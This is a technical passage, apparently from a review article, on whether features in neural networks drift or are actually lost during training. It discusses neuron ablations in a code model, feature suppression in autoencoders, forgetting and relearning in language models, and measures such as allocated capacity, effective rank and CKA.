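Only 16 of the 169 constructs fix a later token in a way that makes the loss easy to test. For example, Python requires a colon after "for x in y". Wilam followed the loss at 24 kinds of such positions. From 84 billion tokens (4 percent of training) onward, the loss stayed flat at 20 of them, rose at four and fell at none. The loss had reached a floor for the learning rate in use, which was not necessarily the lowest the model could reach. In a side run with a falling learning rate and a different mix of data, the loss at seven of 23 positions ended below that floor.

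The carriers never settled for any of the 169 constructs, although Wilam had predicted that most would. After subtracting the 16 percent expected from noise, the share of carriers that changed over 20,000 to 30,000 steps fell from 40 percent early in the record to 30 percent near its end.

After seeing the data, Wilam had to correct the rule for deciding whether a set had settled. Under the original rule, 12 constructs appeared to settle at the same late checkpoint, but only because the rule compared the last checkpoints with closer neighbors than it used for earlier ones. To check the corrected rule, Wilam added artificial settling to the measurements. The rule detected over 99 percent of abrupt cases at every point in training tested, and nearly all gradual ones up to 500 billion tokens. It detected no gradual settling at 1 trillion tokens or later, so it would have missed a construct whose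 carriers were slowly settling near the end of training.

The ablations cover only the 16 constructs with testable positions. The table gives the median extra loss compared with removing random sets:

| Neurons removed | When removed | Extra loss in nats (95% interval) | Constructs above the random average | Constructs above all 320 random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current carriers | 4 billion tokens | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.14) | 12 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
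| Current carriers | 84 billion tokens | 0.25 (0.03 to 0.66) | 14 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Current carriers | 2 trillion tokens | 0.40 (0.10 to 0.70) | 14 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Carriers from 84 billion tokens | 2 trillion tokens | 0.14 (−0.01 to 0.42) | 10 of 14 | 4 of 14 |

Wilam concludes that the model came to depend more on the current carriers throughout training. The increase after 84 billion tokens is less certain than the medians suggest, because the intervals overlap heavily and the number of constructs with effects above those of all random sets stayed at eight. The effects also vary greatly. Removing the carriers of "try", which introduces Python's error handling, raised the loss by 5.95 nats more than removing a random set did, enough to make the correct token nearly 400 times less likely.

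The last row concerns the neurons that carried each construct at 84 billion tokens. Only 14 percent of them were still carriers at the end, and overall Wilam couldn't distinguish removing them from removing a random set. The old neurons still seemed to matter for some constructs, since four of the 14 old sets did more damage when removed than any of the 320 random ones, which should happen by chance to about one set in 321. The direct comparison with the current sets is clearer, as removing the old set did a median of 0.28 nats less damage than removing the current one.

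Throughout this turnover, refitted linear probes classified the constructs with a median accuracy of 0.998 at 4 billion tokens and 0.999 at the two later checkpoints. These accuracies were too close to the maximum to show any change in how much the model used the constructs.

An ablation, like a frozen probe, can become outdated as training continues. A researcher who removed only the neurons found at 84 billion tokens might have concluded that the model no longer used the for-loop feature. To tell drift from disuse, they have to find the neurons that carry the feature again at each checkpoint, as they would refit a probe. The result resembles the finding in mice that task information stays readable while the neurons carrying it change.

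### Backup pathways and shared neurons

Ablation can miss a feature that the model uses if another part of the network makes up for the removal. Suppose two numbers in an activation both encode a feature, and the model gives a warning if either exceeds a threshold. Setting only one of them to zero doesn't change the warning, but setting both to zero stops it. Someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that the model used neither. Such copies were common in the small networks that Jiang tested.

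OpenCoder may also have backup neurons. Of the neurons that left a construct's set of carriers, 57 percent later returned, while only 17 percent of matched neurons outside the set at the time later entered it. Wilam suggests that a larger pool of neurons can carry each construct and that the top 5 percent is a changing sample from that pool. If the rest of the pool compensates when the current carriers are removed, the 0.40 nats understates how much the model uses the constructs. A researcher can check for this by removing progressively larger sets, or by training a new probe after the removal to see whether the feature is still readable.

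The opposite error occurs when the removed neurons also serve other constructs. In OpenCoder, carriers are up to five times as common among neurons that serve many constructs as they would be if spread evenly. A random set contains fewer of these neurons, so removing it should do less damage even if the carriers have no special role in the construct being tested. This could also explain why removing some of the old sets still did so much damage. A stricter control would remove random neurons that serve equally many constructs, or remove the carriers of another construct and measure the loss at the same positions.

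Removing a direction instead of neurons has the same problem. If the cosine between two features' directions is ρ, removing the second direction leaves the first with √(1 − ρ²) of its length, which is 87 percent when ρ is 0.5 and 44 percent when ρ is 0.9. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) demonstrates the extreme case in small autoencoders, which compress 16 numbers, one for each feature, to four and then rebuild all 16. In the main experiment, two features, A and B, pointed in exactly opposite directions. Removing B's direction therefore removed A's as well, and the average squared error in rebuilding A rose from 0.020 to 0.046.

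An oblique projection can remove feature B and leave feature A intact as long as their directions aren't parallel. But it magnifies some activations by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the cosine similarity between the two directions. When ρ is 0.9, that bound is 2.3. This magnification can disturb everything else the model encodes.

### Restoring parts from an earlier checkpoint

Patching tests whether a feature has survived by copying weights or activations from one checkpoint into another and measuring whether the output recovers. Wilam describes an experiment on Pythia models in which Dahiya and Blondin copied an attention head, a component that moves information between token positions, from a late checkpoint into an early one. On a task that involves working out which person a sentence refers to, the copied head produced 35 to 68 percent of the improvement that the model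 would have gained from further training.

To test whether a feature survives, the researcher copies parts of the model in the opposite direction, from the old checkpoint to the new one. They leave the part that should still encode the feature unchanged and replace only the later parts with their old versions. If the output recovers, the new checkpoint still encoded the feature.

#### A feature hidden at the output

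Samanta and colleagues did this with their autoencoders. They first trained each one to rebuild its inputs, then trained the decoder to keep the output for B near zero. They kept the encoder fixed, so the four compressed numbers encoded B exactly as before. The output for B is

ReLU(u·h + b)

where h is the compressed activation, u a set of weights and b an offset, called the bias. Suppose B raises u·h by 0.8 and the bias is −0.1, so that the output is 0.7. If training lowers the bias to −1.2, the sum is −0.4 and the ReLU turns it into zero. The sum still varies with B, but the output no longer does.

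Across 100 networks, the average AUC for detecting B from its output was 0.505 after this training. Restoring only the old bias raised it to 0.815. At a threshold that gave about 1 percent false alarms, the restored output detected 36 percent of the inputs containing B. In a second group of 30 networks, the original AUC was 0.853. Restoring only the bias brought it back to 0.820. Restoring only the weights u brought it to just 0.557, because the lowered bias still kept most outputs at zero. Restoring both recovered the original output exactly, because the encoder hadn't changed.

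Restoration tests need examples without the feature as well as examples with it, because the output can rise even when the feature hasn't been recovered. Samanta and colleagues also tried replacing the ReLU with the absolute value of the sum. This increased the output for B, but the AUC was only 0.16 because the output now responded more to A alone than to B alone.

The results were different when the encoder could also change during suppression:

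| Way of detecting B | AUC with encoder fixed | AUC with encoder trained |
|---|---|---|
| Output after restoring the old bias | 0.820 | 0.501 |
| New linear probe on the compressed activation | 0.867 | 0.511 |
| New nonlinear probe | 0.931 | 0.722 |
| New nonlinear probe, with noise added to the activation | 0.915 | 0.502 |

Training the encoder shrank B's vector from a length of 0.2 to about 0.002. By the refit test with a linear probe, B was lost. The nonlinear probe, which combines many small decision trees, could still detect a trace of B, but adding noise at 10 percent of the activation's original size made it do no better than guessing.

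Most of this shrinkage came from learning to rebuild the other features, not from the pressure to silence B. After suppression, Samanta and colleagues trained the encoder only to rebuild the other 15 features, and B's vector shrank just as much. When they set B to zero in every training input, its vector kept its full length. B was independent of the other features, so its contribution to the four shared numbers was noise for the others, and training reduced that contribution.

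A failed restoration can also mean that the restored part no longer fits the rest of the network. In networks with an extra trainable layer before the output, the AUC for B was 0.787 before suppression, but restoring B's old output weights and bias afterward brought it only to 0.688. The extra layer had changed, so the old weights were applied to different activations. A frozen probe has the same problem. A fair test may need a realignment map or a little extra training first.

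These networks have four hidden units, and the experimenters knew where every feature was. The experiments prove that a feature can be intact even when the output shows no sign of it, but they don't measure how often this happens in language models.

### Spurious forgetting

Research on facts that language models seem to forget offers evidence that a model can keep a feature without using it. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that when performance on an old task drops after training on a new one, the model often still has the knowledge but no longer applies it properly. They call this a loss of "task alignment".

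Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found cases where forgetting partly reversed itself. They trained a small transformer on invented biographies containing facts such as each person's hometown. They split the possible answers into two groups and drew each person's answers from only one group. They then trained the model on new people whose answers all came from the second group. Recall of old facts from the first group dropped sharply, partly recovered, and then slowly declined again. The old facts never reappeared in training, so the model must have recovered them from information still in its weights.

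A simplified model explains the sharp drop. Each fact's subject is a vector

k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e

where μ is common to all subjects and e is particular to one. The dot product of two such vectors is about α, so when training on a new fact moves its representation, it also moves every old one, by about α times as much and in the same direction. Early in training, this common shift raises the scores of the second group's answers, which then beat the correct answers from the first group. But the shift leaves the differences between the old facts mostly intact. It is therefore drift by a shared offset, and the model's output layer fails like a frozen probe with the wrong threshold.

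The shift reverses because a normalization layer keeps the length of the representation fixed. As the common part grows, the part that distinguishes individual facts has to shrink, which eventually interferes with learning the new facts too. Changes to individual facts accumulate more slowly and cause the later decline. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in the old facts' output scores, the sharp drop disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

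They also tested OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, on facts it had answered correctly before fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned it on invented people with randomly assigned employers and cities, recall of the old facts again fell and later recovered. When they fine-tuned it on real products and their manufacturers instead, recall kept falling even after the model had learned every new fact.

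In both cases, much of the old knowledge was still there. Fine-tuning changes each weight matrix from W_old to W_new, and a singular value decomposition splits the difference into parts that each act along a single direction. Palit and colleagues removed the largest part from every matrix, which restored most of the old facts without showing the model new examples of them. Subtracting random matrices of the same size had no effect. The edited model lost some of the new facts, but it recalled more old facts than an earlier checkpoint with the same accuracy on the new ones, so the edit did more than undo part of the training.

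### Does fast relearning prove persistence?

If a model relearns something faster than it first learned it, researchers often take this as a sign that some of the original learning survived. Psychologists have used this measure, known as savings, to study human memory since the nineteenth century. Faster relearning is weaker evidence than the recoveries in Palit and colleagues' experiments, because relearning normally supplies the missing information again.

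A model can also relearn a feature quickly after the feature has disappeared completely from its activations. Suppose a network computes a feature with one weight in its first layer, and the later layers are set up to use the result. Setting that weight to zero removes the feature from every activation, so no probe can find it, but training can restore it by changing only that weight. Relearning speed therefore measures what remains in the weights as a whole, while probes and realignment maps test what the activations encode now.

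The comparison also needs a suitable control, because experience of any kind may speed up learning. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech recognition models on German and then switched them to French, to imitate children adopted into another country. When they connected the later encoder to the original German decoder, the decoder's accuracy fell to 25.9 percent, about the same as with scrambled inputs (25.4 percent). As with any frozen probe, this drop could mean drift or loss.

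When trained on German again, the models reached 70 percent accuracy in 14.3 percent fewer steps than models that had learned only French, and in 12.8 percent fewer steps than models that had learned English before French. The English-trained models had an advantage of less than 2 percent over the French-only ones, so most of the savings came from earlier exposure to German in particular.

Plantinga and colleagues then swapped groups of layers between the German-French and French-only models. They briefly trained the connections on French to make the parts fit together, then taught the models German. Swapping the first four layers reduced the advantage most. Probes also found more information about German speech sounds in the early layers, but part of this increase also appeared in the models that had started with English. The German-French models therefore probably kept low-level sound features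 that help with learning German, rather than an intact command of the language.

Relearning speed also depends on the training material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) studies language models after "unlearning", which is training meant to make them forget selected data. With all three unlearning methods tested, the models recovered the forgotten material more readily from new text with a similar sentence structure than from new text on the same topic. Recovery was also faster when the researchers updated only a small set of added weights than when they retrained the whole model. A researcher who compares relearning across checkpoints therefore has to keep the texts and the training method the same, and slow recovery with one set of texts doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

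## Why features move, and whether movement can destroy them

The four criteria can show whether a feature has moved or been lost by a later checkpoint, but not why. Drift and collapse could have separate causes, or drift could cause collapse. In that case, a feature that has so far only moved may be on its way to being lost.

### Movement at constant loss

Different weights can give a network exactly the same outputs. The simplest case is a two-layer linear network, which turns an input x into a hidden activation W₁x and then an output W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activations but not the output, because Q⁻¹Q cancels. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives all the best solutions for such networks, and the hidden activations can take almost any form. In one solution, the activations for a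 set of items trace the shape of an elephant.

An invertible Q loses no information, since its inverse would restore the old activations. But the solutions that Braun and colleagues describe can also differ in how strongly, if at all, the hidden layer encodes input information that the task doesn't need. These differences don't change the output. The solutions with the smallest weights don't encode this information at all. A network can therefore lose a feature while moving between two equally good solutions, as long as the training task doesn't depend on that feature.

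Random noise can cause this kind of movement. In stochastic gradient descent, each training step uses a small random sample of the data, so it differs a little from the step computed on all the data. Later steps tend to undo changes that raise the loss, but they have no tendency to undo changes that leave the loss unchanged, so those changes add up to a random walk.

Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, calculated this walk for a linear network that learns to copy its input, with a small penalty on large weights. Because of the penalty, Q can only rotate or reflect. Noise that moves the network away from the best solutions changes the lengths of the representations and the angles between them, but these changes average out to zero. Noise along the set of best solutions turns all the representations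 together, and this rotation accumulates. For normally distributed inputs with n dimensions, the drift rate is

D = η³γ⁴(n − 1)(n + 2) / (16(1 − γ))

where η is the learning rate, γ is the strength of the penalty, and D is half the mean squared angle by which a representation turns per step. Doubling the learning rate makes drift eight times faster. The theory also predicts that representations of frequent inputs drift more slowly than those of rare ones. Simulations with more than 10,000 copies of the network matched the predicted rates closely.

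This kind of drift can be extremely slow. With the values from one of Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's main comparisons (n = 10, η = 0.005 and γ = 0.04), a representation would take about 200 billion steps to turn by one radian (57 degrees), whereas Dingeto's frozen probes failed within 1,500 steps. The networks are too different for a direct comparison, but the gap suggests that much of the drift in language models comes from continued learning rather than from noise around a finished solution. OpenCoder's neurons kept turning over after its loss on the tested positions had flattened, but that could also have come from learning, because the model was still training on everything else.

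Information that a network has learned to ignore can also cause drift. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, studied four kinds of small network. One keeps the m input directions with the most variance and discards the other n − m. Once it has learned to do this, each update is proportional to the product of the kept and discarded parts of the input, so the discarded part acts as noise on the weights that encode the kept part. If each kept direction has variance 1 and each discarded one has a small variance λ, the drift rate is about η³λ²(m − 1)(n − m)/8, so doubling λ makes drift four times faster.

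On images of handwritten digits, Pashakhanloo again saw an approximate rotation. The theory predicts that drift stops when the network has enough dimensions to keep the whole input. Van der Veldt and colleagues take this work to suggest that learning new tasks could speed up the drift of old representations. They also cite an experiment with the opposite result, in which mice exposed to new environments showed slower drift in their representation of a familiar one.

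### Noise that favors some solutions

A random walk can also have a preferred direction. Ratzon and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer to predict what a simulated animal would see next as it moved along a corridor, and added random noise to each update. The network learned the task quickly. As training continued, the loss stayed the same, but more and more neurons became inactive. The neurons that remained active carried more information about the animal's position.

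This is an example of implicit regularization, a bias toward some solutions that comes from the training process rather than from a term in the loss. Suppose a network has two weights, x and y, and its loss is ½x²y². When y is 0, the loss is zero whatever x is. If x is 3 and noise moves y to 0.1, the gradient is 0.9 for y and 0.03 for x. If noise moves y to −0.1, the gradient for y becomes −0.9, but the gradient for x is still 0.03. The corrections to y cancel over time, while x keeps shrinking. The network moves toward a flatter region, where noise in y has less effect on the loss.

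In this network, silencing neurons has the same effect, since small changes to a silent neuron's weights don't alter the output. Ratzon and colleagues ran 1,151 simulations with various tasks and learning rules, and nearly all showed fast learning followed by slow, directed movement. With ordinary gradient descent and no noise, nothing changed after the initial learning.

In Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's model, the representations rotate but their overall statistics stay constant. Ratzon and colleagues instead predict that the number of active neurons will fall for a while before the movement becomes undirected. In four hippocampal datasets from different labs, they found fewer active or position-coding cells over time, and the remaining cells were more informative. They suggest that most studies of drift missed this phase because the animals already knew the environment well.

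In Ratzon and colleagues' simulations, the information needed for the task survived. But *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) shows that noise can also remove neurons that would have lowered the loss. With most common activation functions, if all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero, their gradients are zero too, so training can't revive the neuron. Similarly, two neurons with identical weights receive identical updates and stay identical.

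Noise can push weights into these traps because it gets weaker as they get closer. Suppose each step multiplies a weight by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1, but one step of each kind leaves the weight at 0.75 of its original size, so it usually shrinks toward zero. In one dimension, zero is a trap if

L″ + ½D″ > 0

where L″ is the curvature of the loss at zero and D″ measures how quickly the noise grows away from zero. With enough noise, this can hold even when L″ is negative, so that any small move away from zero would lower the loss. The noise increases with the learning rate and decreases with the number of examples per step. Chen and colleagues also found signs of this attraction in trained deep networks.

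A feature can survive the loss of a neuron, because other neurons may encode it too. But a layer with fewer distinct neurons has fewer dimensions, so its features have to overlap more.

### Allocated capacity

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) gives the most explicit account of how movement can lead to loss. It treats an activation as a sum of feature vectors φ_i, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is present in the input. Training can rotate or scale a feature vector. Rotating it toward another vector makes the two features overlap more, and shrinking it makes the feature fade. Either change can also cause readout misalignment, in which later layers read the feature with weights that suited its old vector. If the readout is only misaligned, changing those weights can correct it.

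Overlap and fading can make the feature itself harder to read. Masip and colleagues measure this with allocated capacity, which earlier research on overlapping features introduced:

C_i = (φ_i·φ_i)² / Σ_j (φ_i·φ_j)²

The sum covers every feature in the layer, including feature i. Two orthogonal vectors of length 1 each have a capacity of 1. If the cosine between them is 0.8, each has a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.64), or 0.61. Halving the first vector then lowers its capacity to 0.0625/(0.0625 + 0.16), or 0.28, and raises the second's to 0.86.

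But halving an orthogonal vector leaves its capacity at 1, because the formula ignores noise. The feature that shrank to a tenth of its length in the two-dimensional background example would also keep a capacity of 1. To compare capacity with a refitted probe's AUC, suppose that example had a second feature, also of length 2, that is present half the time:

| Cosine with second feature | Length of first feature | Capacity of first feature | AUC of refitted probe |
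|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.56 |

A feature with a capacity of 0.61 can be easier to read than one with a capacity of 1. A feature can also have a perfect linear readout without being orthogonal to all the others, although Masip and colleagues say otherwise. Suppose the two vectors are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). A readout with weights (1, −4/3) gives 1 for the first and 0 for the second, so without noise it recovers the first feature exactly. However, the large weights amplify any noise. Overlap makes perfect recovery impossible in general only when there are more features than dimensions, which is called superposition.

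### What a new task does to old features

Masip and colleagues analyze a toy network that predicts ŷ = w·Σ_j f_jφ_j, where f_j is the strength of feature j and w is the readout. They assume that training can adjust each feature vector directly. After learning task A, the network gets a new readout and learns task B by gradient descent on the squared error. The average change to a feature vector per step is then

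Δφ_i = −η (Σ_j γ_jM_ij − β_i) w

Here γ_j = w·φ_j measures how strongly the readout responds to feature j, M_ij is the average of f_if_j on task B, and β_i is the average of yf_i, where y is the correct answer. The bracket equals the average of (ŷ − y)f_i, so it is large when the prediction error ŷ − y depends strongly on how much of feature i is present.

Learning can increase overlap because every feature that is active in task B moves along the same line, w. Suppose two feature vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), w is (0, 1), and training moves the first vector to (1, 0.5). The first feature's capacity falls from 1 to 0.86, and the second's falls from 1 to 0.80 even though its vector hasn't moved.

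The best case for old features is a new task that doesn't activate them. Then f_i is always zero, the bracket vanishes, and the vector doesn't move. The worst case in the analysis is a new task that activates the old features but requires them to contribute in the opposite direction. Features that are active but irrelevant to the new task are also at risk, because nothing in the new loss rewards keeping them readable. They leave the new outputs unaffected only if they lie in directions that no readout responds to. In a layer with 20 dimensions, five independent readouts leave 15 such directions.

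Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at each step, so a feature can fade even if it receives no other updates. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, such a feature's vector loses 0.01 percent of its length per step and has 37 percent left after 10,000 steps. If other features keep their lengths, any that overlap with it will take over some of its capacity.

Depth adds to the risk because several layers have to work together to produce a feature. Masip and colleagues conjecture that fading is then more likely than a change of direction, since any one layer can weaken the feature, while preserving its direction takes coordination. If each of six layers kept 90 percent of the feature's strength, 53 percent would remain.

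If both tasks share one classifier, training on new classes adds an update that suppresses features linked to the old classes, because the correct output for every old class is now zero. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the size of this update depends on the probability the network gives to the old classes. The update nearly disappears when the network rarely confuses them with the new ones.

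### The toy experiments

To test the analysis, Masip and colleagues trained networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions on five tasks in a row, with five readouts per task. Each feature was absent from about 90 percent of the inputs. They scored accuracy as 1/(1 + mean squared error) and defined forgetting as the fraction of an old task's accuracy lost after later training.

When the tasks used separate features, there was almost no forgetting. When all features were active in every task, forgetting was 0.21 if they contributed in the same way each time, 0.33 if their contributions were opposite, and 0.36 if their contributions were unrelated. So forgetting was highest when the new task activated features it didn't need, not when the tasks directly conflicted.

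Refitted probes showed how much of this forgetting was real loss. When the contributions stayed the same, forgetting with refitted probes was close to zero. The old readouts gave answers that were too large because the feature vectors had grown by about 44 percent. When half the features were shared and the contributions were unrelated, forgetting was 0.26 with the old readouts and 0.12 with refitted probes, so a little over half of the drop came from misalignment.

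When the tasks conflicted completely, refitted probes still showed forgetting of 0.16, even though the features' lengths and capacities had both increased. Masip and colleagues attribute this to how the features were packed together. Rotating a single feature can destroy information without changing allocated capacity. Suppose an activation has only one number and two features have the vectors 1 and −1. The activation is then f₁ − f₂, which is enough for a task that depends only on their difference. If the second vector flips to 1, the activation becomes f₁ + f₂, and no readout can recover the difference. Both features have a capacity of 0.5 before and after the flip, because the formula squares the dot products, which removes their signs.

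Adding more readouts or more linear layers made forgetting worse. With deeper encoders, old features lost most of their capacity when the tasks shared features. Even with separate features there was some forgetting, mainly because the old readouts no longer matched the lengths of the vectors. The protection in the best case therefore depends on each feature vector being able to change independently. In a deeper network, features share weights, so training on one can move another that isn't present in the data.

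Another set of toy experiments suggests that overlapping features are most at risk when they are weak. In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on a series of tasks while replaying some old examples. For each feature, they tracked the vector's length R and an overlap score S, the sum of the squared projections of all other feature vectors onto its direction. They also fitted an equation for how R changes over time. Weak features with heavy overlap shrank most, while strong features tended to keep their length even when they overlapped.

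Allocated capacity can be written in terms of these two measures as C = R²/(R² + S). Features with low capacity therefore tend to fade further, which lowers their capacity again. The evidence is limited, because Wasilewski and colleagues measured vector lengths rather than the network's performance on old tasks, and the coefficients of the fitted equation varied between runs. However, the main pattern, that overlap harms weak features most, was stable.

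### Fading in a vision transformer

Masip and colleagues also looked for these changes in a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The network had six layers and 128-dimensional activations. They split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each, starting with dogs and trucks, and trained the network for 100 epochs on each task, with a separate classifier for each task and no weight decay. They repeated this with four random seeds.

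After the last task, they trained crosscoders on the checkpoints from all five stages. Each crosscoder had 192 entries, and up to six could be active at once. For each task, they followed the five entries that best predicted the correct class and that the classifier relied on most. Many of these responded to backgrounds, such as asphalt or grass, and stayed active in later tasks. This resembles the risky case in the toy network, where features are active but no longer contribute in the same way.

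In the last layer, accuracy on each task fell as the network learned new ones. The entries' capacities stayed fairly stable when calculated with all vectors scaled to the same length, so overlap didn't seem to be the main cause. The lengths generally grew while the network learned a task and shrank afterward, but the lengths for the first task's entries increased after the second task, cats and cars, probably because the two tasks shared features.

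To test whether misalignment explained the forgetting, Masip and colleagues built a new classifier for each old task from the entries' current vectors, weighted by their original importance. This restored accuracy on the first task but helped only slightly on the others, so they concluded that fading was the main cause.

That conclusion is tentative. The new classifier used only a few entries with fixed weights, so a probe refitted on labels might have recovered more. Fading matters only if a feature fades relative to noise or to other features. The crosscoders' training also included a small penalty on vector length, which may have exaggerated the fading.

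The results also varied with layer and training setup. In two earlier layers, the entries' lengths and capacities grew as the network learned more tasks. This fits Davari and colleagues' finding that probes on the early blocks of an image network lost little or no accuracy. When all tasks shared one classifier, the last layer's vectors shrank less and overlap seemed to matter more.

### Turning together and turning apart

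Drift can cause collapse, depending on whether features move together or separately. Rotating all the features together preserves their dot products, so their overlaps and capacities stay the same. If the noise rotates with them, a refitted probe also performs as well as before. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov derived this kind of joint rotation for a network that has finished learning. If one feature rotates toward another while the rest stay fixed, as can happen when a network learns a new task, the two become harder to tell apart.

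This answer assumes that each feature lies along one direction and that researchers know all the features that share the layer. A crosscoder gives only an approximate list of those features, and any feature missing from the list is also missing from the sum in the capacity formula.

Even an accurately measured drop in capacity doesn't prove that information was lost. For example, training might shear the whole activation, noise included, so that (1, 0) stays in place and (0, 1) moves to (0.8, 0.6). The capacity of each of two features along those axes would drop from 1 to 0.61, but a realignment map could undo the shear completely. Something like this probably happened in Dingeto's drift experiment, where the maps that fully repaired the frozen probes had to stretch and shear as well as rotate.

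## How much is really lost: the evidence for collapse

Movement can destroy a feature in theory and in toy networks, but that doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training. Duan's new detectors typically recovered nearly all the performance that the old ones had lost, so most of the apparent loss in those models was drift. Other researchers report that ordinary fine-tuning causes "representational collapse". These findings conflict less than they seem, because most studies of collapse measure the activations as a whole and don't test whether any particular feature survived.

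### The original claim

Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, defined representational collapse as the degradation of a pretrained model's generalizable representations during fine-tuning. On their account, the wide range of information in the activations shrinks to what the current task needs. They measured this with refitted probes. They rejected the distance between old and new activations as a measure because adding a constant to every activation changes the distance but not what the activations encode. They also rejected mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, because it is hard to estimate in high dimensions.

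Their experiments used RoBERTa, a language model, and GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. In the first experiment, they fine-tuned the model to classify the sentiment of sentences, froze it, and trained a linear layer on top for each of six other tasks. In the second, they fine-tuned it on sentiment and then on three more tasks in turn, and fitted a new sentiment probe after each task. In the third, they fine-tuned it on a cycle of four tasks, repeated three times.

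They compared standard fine-tuning with a method of their own, R3F, which adds this term to the loss:

λ KL(g(f(x)) ‖ g(f(x + z)))

Here f produces the representation, g is the classifier, z is random noise added to the input, and KL is a symmetric measure of how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ. The term penalizes the model when a little noise changes its predictions. A variant, R4F, also limits how much the classifier can amplify changes in the representation. On all six tasks, standard fine-tuning gave the worst probe scores and R3F or R4F gave the best. In the second experiment, the sentiment probes deteriorated more under standard fine-tuning.

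Aghajanyan and colleagues show these probe scores only in charts. They give exact figures for performance on the tasks themselves, where the gains were often small. For example, R4F raised average accuracy on a test in 15 languages from 80.9 to 81.4 percent.

The first experiment compares fine-tuned models only with each other. Suppose a probe scores 70 percent after standard fine-tuning and 75 percent after R3F. If the pretrained model would have scored 80, both methods lost information, but if it would have scored 65, both added some. The second experiment has a baseline, but it is a model that had just learned sentiment, so part of the later decline may only have undone that gain. The probes were also applied to the top of the network, so they would have missed any information that survived in earlier layers.

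### Probes before and after fine-tuning

*What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020) compares BERT, a model closely related to RoBERTa, with its own fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuning on three tasks changed scores on probes for linguistic structure by about as much as changing the random seed did (0.7 F1 points in both cases). The gap between BERT and the study's lexical and randomized baselines was much larger, so the probes could have detected a substantial loss. Fine-tuning on a grammatical task, working out which word depends on which, improved scores on syntax probes from the fifth layer upward.

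Other studies found larger changes. *Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model* (2020) ran 68 probing tasks on BERT and found that it tended to encode the linguistic properties they test less precisely after fine-tuning. The amount of training data may explain some of the disagreement. In *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models* (2022), models fine-tuned on larger datasets changed more, and cutting one dataset from 393,000 examples to 7,000 narrowed the gap in probe scores between the fine-tuned model and the original. The scores could also recover when the model was fine-tuned again on another task with a similar amount of data. A loss after one stage of training is therefore not always permanent, although the further training may have rebuilt the information rather than uncovered information that was still there.

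Even a refitted probe can lose accuracy for more than one reason. *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* (2020) found that fine-tuning substantially changed probe accuracy for some combinations of model and task, but that it also changed the models' attention, which determines which words each activation draws on. A probe on a sentence's overall activation could therefore do worse even though the information is still present at individual words. The study concludes that its probes can't show whether the models had forgotten anything.

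These results support a weaker version of the claim by Aghajanyan and colleagues. Fine-tuning can make features harder to read, especially with a lot of data, but in BERT the losses were often small and depended on the feature and the task.

### Effective rank, anisotropy and CKA

Probes need labels for every feature, so many researchers measure the overall shape of the activations instead. *RankMe* (2022) found that, for image networks trained without labels, one such measure, a single number computed from unlabeled images, predicts how well a network's representations will perform on other datasets.

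That number is the effective rank. To compute it, a researcher collects activations for many inputs, usually subtracts their average, and finds the singular values, which measure the spread along each principal direction. Dividing each value by their sum gives proportions p_i, and

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values, each divided by their sum. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, while values of 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.2. Some studies instead use variances, which are proportional to the squares of the singular values. The second example then gives only 1.2, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

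Anisotropy is the tendency of activations to point in similar directions, usually measured by the average cosine between pairs of activations. It can be high just because all activations share an offset. Adding 20 to the second number of every activation in the two-dimensional background example would raise the average cosine to about 0.995, yet a refitted probe would still score 0.92. Subtracting the average activation before computing the cosines removes this effect.

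The third common measure, CKA, compares two checkpoints. If X and Y hold their activations for the same inputs, with the averages subtracted, the linear version is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Suppose training deletes some principal directions and leaves the rest alone. If λ_i is the original variance along direction i, the formula reduces to

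CKA = √(Σ_kept λ_i² / Σ_all λ_i²)

The directions with the largest variance dominate the score because the variances are squared. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves a similar quadratic dependence for changes to a single direction.

#### Why these measures can miss a feature or report a false loss

Suppose an activation has four directions with equal spread, and a feature that a refitted probe reads with an AUC of 0.92 lies along the fourth. First, the spread along the first direction grows tenfold. Then training replaces whatever the fourth direction encoded with something unrelated of the same size:

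| Change | Effective rank | CKA with the checkpoint before the change | AUC of refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first direction grows tenfold | falls from 4 to 2.2 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| Unrelated content replaces the feature | stays at 2.2 | 0.9999 | 0.50 |

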